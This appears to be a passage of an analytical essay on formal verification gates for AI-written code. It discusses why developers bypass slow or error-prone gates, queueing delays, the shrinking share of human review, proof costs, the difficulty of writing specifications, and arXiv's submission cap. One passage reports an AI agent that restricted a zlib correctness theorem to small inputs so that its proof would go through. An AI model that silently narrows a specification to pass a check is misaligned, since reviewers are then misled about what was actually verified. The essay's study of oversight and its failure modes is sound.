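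The machine survey suggests that people may not tolerate friction even when they understand the danger. Workers who defeat a guard risk losing a hand, and F-16 pilots ignored or switched off collision warnings that annoyed them, although their own lives were at stake. A developer who bypasses a gate often puts only other people at risk. But the survey did not compare similar machines with more and less convenient guards, so it doesn't show how much better design would help.

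Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked developers at Microsoft how many false alarms they would accept. About 90% said they would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, but only about half would if 15% were false, and about a quarter if 20% were.

These answers are hard to apply to a gate. First, the developers were judging the share of warnings that are false, while a gate's false-rejection rate is the share of safe outputs it refuses, and the two can differ greatly. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and auto mode blocks 83% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the safe ones, it would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones out of 10,000. About 83% of its blocks would then be mistakes. Second, most of the surveyed developers would presumably reject a tool with that share of false warnings, but auto mode's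 users may hardly notice because the agent usually handles the block itself.

The rejection rate people will tolerate also depends on how long each rejection takes to resolve. In the earlier bypass example, the developer waits 10 minutes, and a bypass is equivalent to losing 27 minutes. If a rejection takes two hours to resolve, complying is worthwhile only while the gate rejects less than 17 ÷ 120 = 14% of changes. If automatic repair reduces that time to 50 minutes, the limit rises to 34%. The timing of reports can matter too. When it changed for Infer, the fix rate rose from almost zero to over 70% with the same share of false reports.

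### How to test the claim directly

A proper test would randomly vary a gate's friction, keep its specification the same, and count bypasses. A company about to introduce a faster checker could give it first to a randomly chosen half of its teams. Nobody's gate would become slower, and the remaining teams would get the new checker when the test ended. The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share workarounds.

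Latency and false rejections need separate tests, since they may affect bypassing differently. To test latency, the company could give some teams more computing power for the same checker. To test false rejections, it could give some teams a more precise checker and delay its verdicts so that all teams wait equally long. A third test could leave both unchanged but offer some teams automatic repair.

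Bypasses are harder to count than rejections because the gate has no record of outputs that bypass it. The company would have to compare everything that goes into use with the gate's list of approvals. It should also count new exceptions, changes moved to a lower risk tier and edits to the specification, because people could use these to avoid the check while appearing to comply. Trębacz and colleagues already monitor latency, rejections and how often users override Auto-review, which would help explain why bypassing changed.

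The test would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bypassing from 25% to 20%, using the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

changes in each group, if every change is independent. But changes by the same team tend to be similar. If each team submits 100 changes and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, to about 6,500 changes from 65 teams in each group. Only a large company could run such a test alone, although several smaller ones could combine their results.

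Anthropic could estimate how making auto mode the default affected bypassing, using data it probably already has. In August it made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans but at first left it optional for Enterprise customers. Suppose that over the following weeks, the share of sessions without checks fell from 25% to 15% on those three plans and from 25% to 22% among Enterprise customers. The difference of 7 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the new default's effect.

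Enterprise customers may differ from the others in ways that affect the trend, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomised test. It would also measure the combined effect of fewer prompts, a new default and a different checker. To isolate the effect of fewer prompts, Anthropic could randomly vary how often auto mode interrupts users while applying the same rules to their actions, and count how many users switch the checks off over several months.

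## Can checking keep up with the volume of AI output?

People will get frustrated even with a gate they like if work arrives faster than the checker can handle it. Waiting times can grow much faster than output. At a fixed false-rejection rate, doubling the output doubles the number of false rejections. If output doubled five times, the gate's owner would have to cut a false-rejection rate of 5% to about 0.16% to keep that number steady.

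### How delay grows with load

Suppose a check takes a minute on average, so the gate can handle 60 an hour. The queue formula from the rebound example, s ÷ (1 − λ × s), then gives these times:

| Submissions per hour | Share of time the machine is busy | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |

When the load rises by 9%, from 54 to 59 submissions an hour, the delay becomes six times as long. At 60 or more, the queue never reaches a stable length. At 66, the backlog grows by six every hour, so after a week about 1,000 submissions are waiting and a new one takes 17 hours to get a verdict.

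The formula assumes a single machine, random arrivals at a steady average rate, and exponentially distributed checking times, meaning that most checks are short and longer ones are increasingly rare. Waits are longer if AI agents submit work in bursts or if checking times vary more than the formula assumes.

Formal checks can vary a great deal. If submissions still arrive at random but a check can take any time t, the average wait before a check starts is

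λ × (average of t²) ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average of t)).

In the earlier example of a shared definition, 99 edits out of 100 took 2 seconds to check and one took 30 minutes, for an average of 20 seconds. If the machine is busy half the time, the exponential model predicts an average wait of 20 seconds before a check starts. The true average is over 13 minutes, because quick edits have to wait behind the long one.

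Adding machines solves most of this problem. With 59 submissions an hour, a second machine serving the same queue cuts the average time to a verdict from an hour to about 80 seconds. But people still do a lot of the checking of AI-written code, and adding people is much harder than adding machines.

### Output has grown faster than human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

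The company kept merging changes instead of letting them pile up, and AI reviewers took over much of the work. They covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. People reviewed 68%, down from 89%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, roughly nine times as many went without human review as before.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

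*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People continued to review about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they reviewed a smaller share of changes with stronger signs of automation. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

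A formal checker's load depends on where the gate sits in the production process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate the effect of adopting three generations of AI coding tools. With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

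A gate that checks every commit would therefore receive almost three times as many submissions as before, while one that checks releases would receive only 30% more, although each release might contain more code. The researchers also found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total usage. Much of the extra output may never matter enough to need a strict check.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the human work between stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. If both have equal weight at one stage, that stage's output is

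(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%.

Human bottlenecks currently keep most of the growth in code from reaching a gate at the release stage. If companies replaced human review with proofs, more work would reach that gate, which is a version of the sceptics' rebound argument.

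### What a machine-checked proof now costs

Writing a proof for every change used to take far too much work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day's work per line.

AI has quickly changed this. In 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested whether models could write both a program and its proof from a specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only proof hints, the best model's success rate had risen from 68% to 89% in about a year.

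In May, *VeriContest* (2026) introduced a benchmark of programming competition problems. Models did badly at first, with GPT-5.5 proving only 14% of the supplied programs correct in one attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 programs. Translating the programs and specifications into Lean gave 1,325 theorems, and three Claude Opus 5.5 agents proved them all in about 35 hours. The researchers then tried cheaper models and the benchmark's original task.

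| Run | Proved | Average cost of a proof | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 on every theorem | 1,325 of 1,325 | $1.35 | 3.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, with Opus 5.5 taking over when it failed | 1,325 of 1,325 | at least $0.48 | 32 minutes |
| Sonnet 5.5 at low effort, on the 50 theorems that took Opus longest | 50 of 50 | $2.36 | 16 minutes |
| Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, for the 50 programs with the longest published proofs | 49 of 50 | $1.12 | 6 minutes |

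The rise from 14% to 100% overstates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and the later agents had up to 40, with feedback after each. The last row is a fairer comparison, but it still allowed 10 attempts, and Opus 5.5 may have seen the published proofs during training. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. Competition problems are also short puzzles with clear answers.

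Results on other software vary. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports that an earlier agent, AutoRocq, running on GPT-6 Sol, proved only 94 of 200 statements from a software verification competition, up from 86 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much older model. Both versions of ProofCoder's own agent did better than AutoRocq, so the design of the agent still matters. *RAIN* (2026), another agent for the proof assistant Rocq, proved more than 90% of the theorems in several benchmarks.

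At $1.35 a proof, the cost would be manageable for the company that He and colleagues studied. If each change needed one theorem, proving the 44 changes a developer makes each month would cost about $60. If each needed ten theorems, it would cost about $600, still less than the $856 per developer that the company was already spending on Claude Code in April 2026. Changes to a large commercial codebase could be much harder to prove than competition programs.

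Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of how fast, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year for the same performance, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Even at the 3-fold rate, the $1.35 proof would cost about 45 cents a year later, so a company whose output tripled in that time would pay about the same in total.

These results support ARIA's decision to stop fine-tuning specialised models and rely on general-purpose ones. They also suggest that finding proofs is unlikely to be the main limit for long.

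### Finding a proof, checking it and choosing what to prove

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right is quick. A proof checker examines each step, so its work grows with the length of the proof, not with the number of dead ends the generator explored. The eBPF checker described earlier took about three seconds to check its largest proofs.

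If the gate requires a certificate with each submission, the long search happens before the work reaches the queue. The gate then only has to run the checker, so its owner can run several. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent versions of Lean's small checker written in different programming languages. If two of these versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

Somebody still has to choose what to prove, and AI is less reliable at this. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Without help, the model wrote patches that passed the projects' hidden tests in 85% of cases. Asking it to write its own specification and verify its code against that specification made almost no difference. Giving it a correct specification raised the success rate to 95%. Part of this gain came from the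 specification revealing which code to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88%.

In a separate test, 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the problem. Suppose a bug report describes a program that mishandles dates both when it saves a file and when it opens one. If the specification covers only saving, a patch that leaves opening broken can still have a valid proof.

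The auditors were language models, so the 56% is an estimate. A patch can also succeed even when its specification is incomplete. When the model wrote both the specification and the patch, about half the specifications for successful patches failed the audit, compared with 92% of those for unsuccessful patches.

Reviewing the specifications for 10,000 changes would take 2,500 hours if each review took a person 15 minutes. The proofs would cost only $13,500 at Serbanuta and colleagues' average, assuming one theorem per change. Most changes in the queue would then be waiting for someone to review their specifications instead of for the checker.

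A standing safety rule takes much less expert time per change. If experts spend 200 hours writing and testing a rule about who may move customers' money, and it applies to all 10,000 changes, that is 72 seconds per change. The time needed to write specifications therefore limits proving that each change does what its author intended more than it limits enforcing a few rules that every change must obey. The experts would still have to revise the rule when the system changed.

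### How much people can specify

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects formal verification to become mainstream because AI will make proofs much cheaper. He accepts that the hard part will then be writing the specification, but considers this "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand.

De Moura (2026), who created Lean, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* He wants to "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work", while engineers concentrate on saying precisely what a system must do. As a shortcut, he suggests they use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For example, a program that finds the shortest delivery route by trying every route is easy to get right. An AI system could write a faster one and prove that it always finds a route of the same length.

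De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. An AI agent translated it into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always restores the original. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the proof ran to 32,000 lines and that the theorem covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a limit that the plain-language requirement does not mention. He explains that the agent chose the limit to complete the proof and that a human engineer would probably remove it. But a gate that accepted this theorem would give no assurance about larger files, and a reviewer could easily miss that.

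Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is more sceptical, although the company does formal verification for clients and would presumably gain if more systems were suitable for it. It predicts that easier proofs will let people verify every compiler and small operating-system kernel, but that they will then run out of suitable systems. It argues that most other systems have no precise and coherent specification to write down. They have slides, manuals, tests and customers' expectations that contradict one another, and clients often have no opinion about the cases a complete specification would have to settle.

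Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF document format, which has a maintained standard and many implementations. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. PDF readers try to open faulty documents because users blame the software when a file won't open, and each reader repairs the faults slightly differently. The resulting specification matched neither what real readers did nor any agreed view of what they should do. Better AI would not settle what readers should do, because people would still have to decide what they want.

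Both sides expect proofs to be easy to produce, so they mainly disagree about how many systems people can specify. Galois' argument is strongest against complete specifications, which a safety gate does not need. Galois itself cites Rust's ban on memory errors as a simple rule that applies to many different programs. A gate for a PDF reader could enforce the same rule without anyone having to specify what counts as a valid PDF.

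Many important rules are harder to state than that one. A company can specify that an agent must not pay more than €2,000, but not easily that it must not pay a dishonest supplier. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the gaps between a specification, the program and the real world as a central objection. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models are far too large to verify, but this does not apply to a gate that checks only a model's output.

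### When finding flaws outpaces fixing them

A fast checker can also create work for people later in the process. If an AI system reports 5,000 flaws a month in widely used software and its maintainers can fix only 200, the backlog grows by 4,800 every month.

The maintainers must confirm each flaw, write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and publish it. Faster discovery does not speed up any of these steps. A formal gate could overwhelm developers in the same way if it refused thousands of changes and left people to repair them. Repair loops avoid much of this by sending refused changes back to the generator, whose capacity can grow with its output.

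Flaws in released software are also more urgent than rejections at a gate, because people are already using the software. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving software correct before release, which would eliminate whole classes of flaws instead of leaving people to patch them one at a time.

### Rationing entry instead of lowering the standard

The owner of an overloaded gate can limit how much each user submits instead of loosening the checks. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review, set such a limit in October 2026.

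arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The previous doubling took eight years. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests, and arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, so it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation.

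arXiv could have accepted papers with less scrutiny, but it rationed submissions instead. It had already tightened one standard in 2025, when it announced that position papers and review articles would need peer review, as Avasthi (2026) recounts. This is some evidence against the view that pressure always loosens a gate, although arXiv may face less commercial pressure than an AI company.

Rationing has its own drawbacks. Avasthi objects that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author with two rejections has to wait until the next month. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A limit on each person also can't hold down the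 total if enough new people submit papers.

If a company rations the use of a formal gate, limiting each team's monthly checking time would work better than limiting its number of checks. An agent could bundle ten changes into one check, but the bundle would use more checking time. A team that used up its time would still have a strong reason to bypass the gate. In the earlier bypass example, going around the gate was as bad for a team as a 27-minute delay, which is far shorter than the wait for the next month's quota.

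Requiring a certificate with every submission is a gentler form of rationing. Teams can submit as much as they like as long as they do the work of finding the proofs, and the gate runs only the quick final check. arXiv cannot do this because authors cannot attach evidence of a paper's quality that a small program could verify in seconds.
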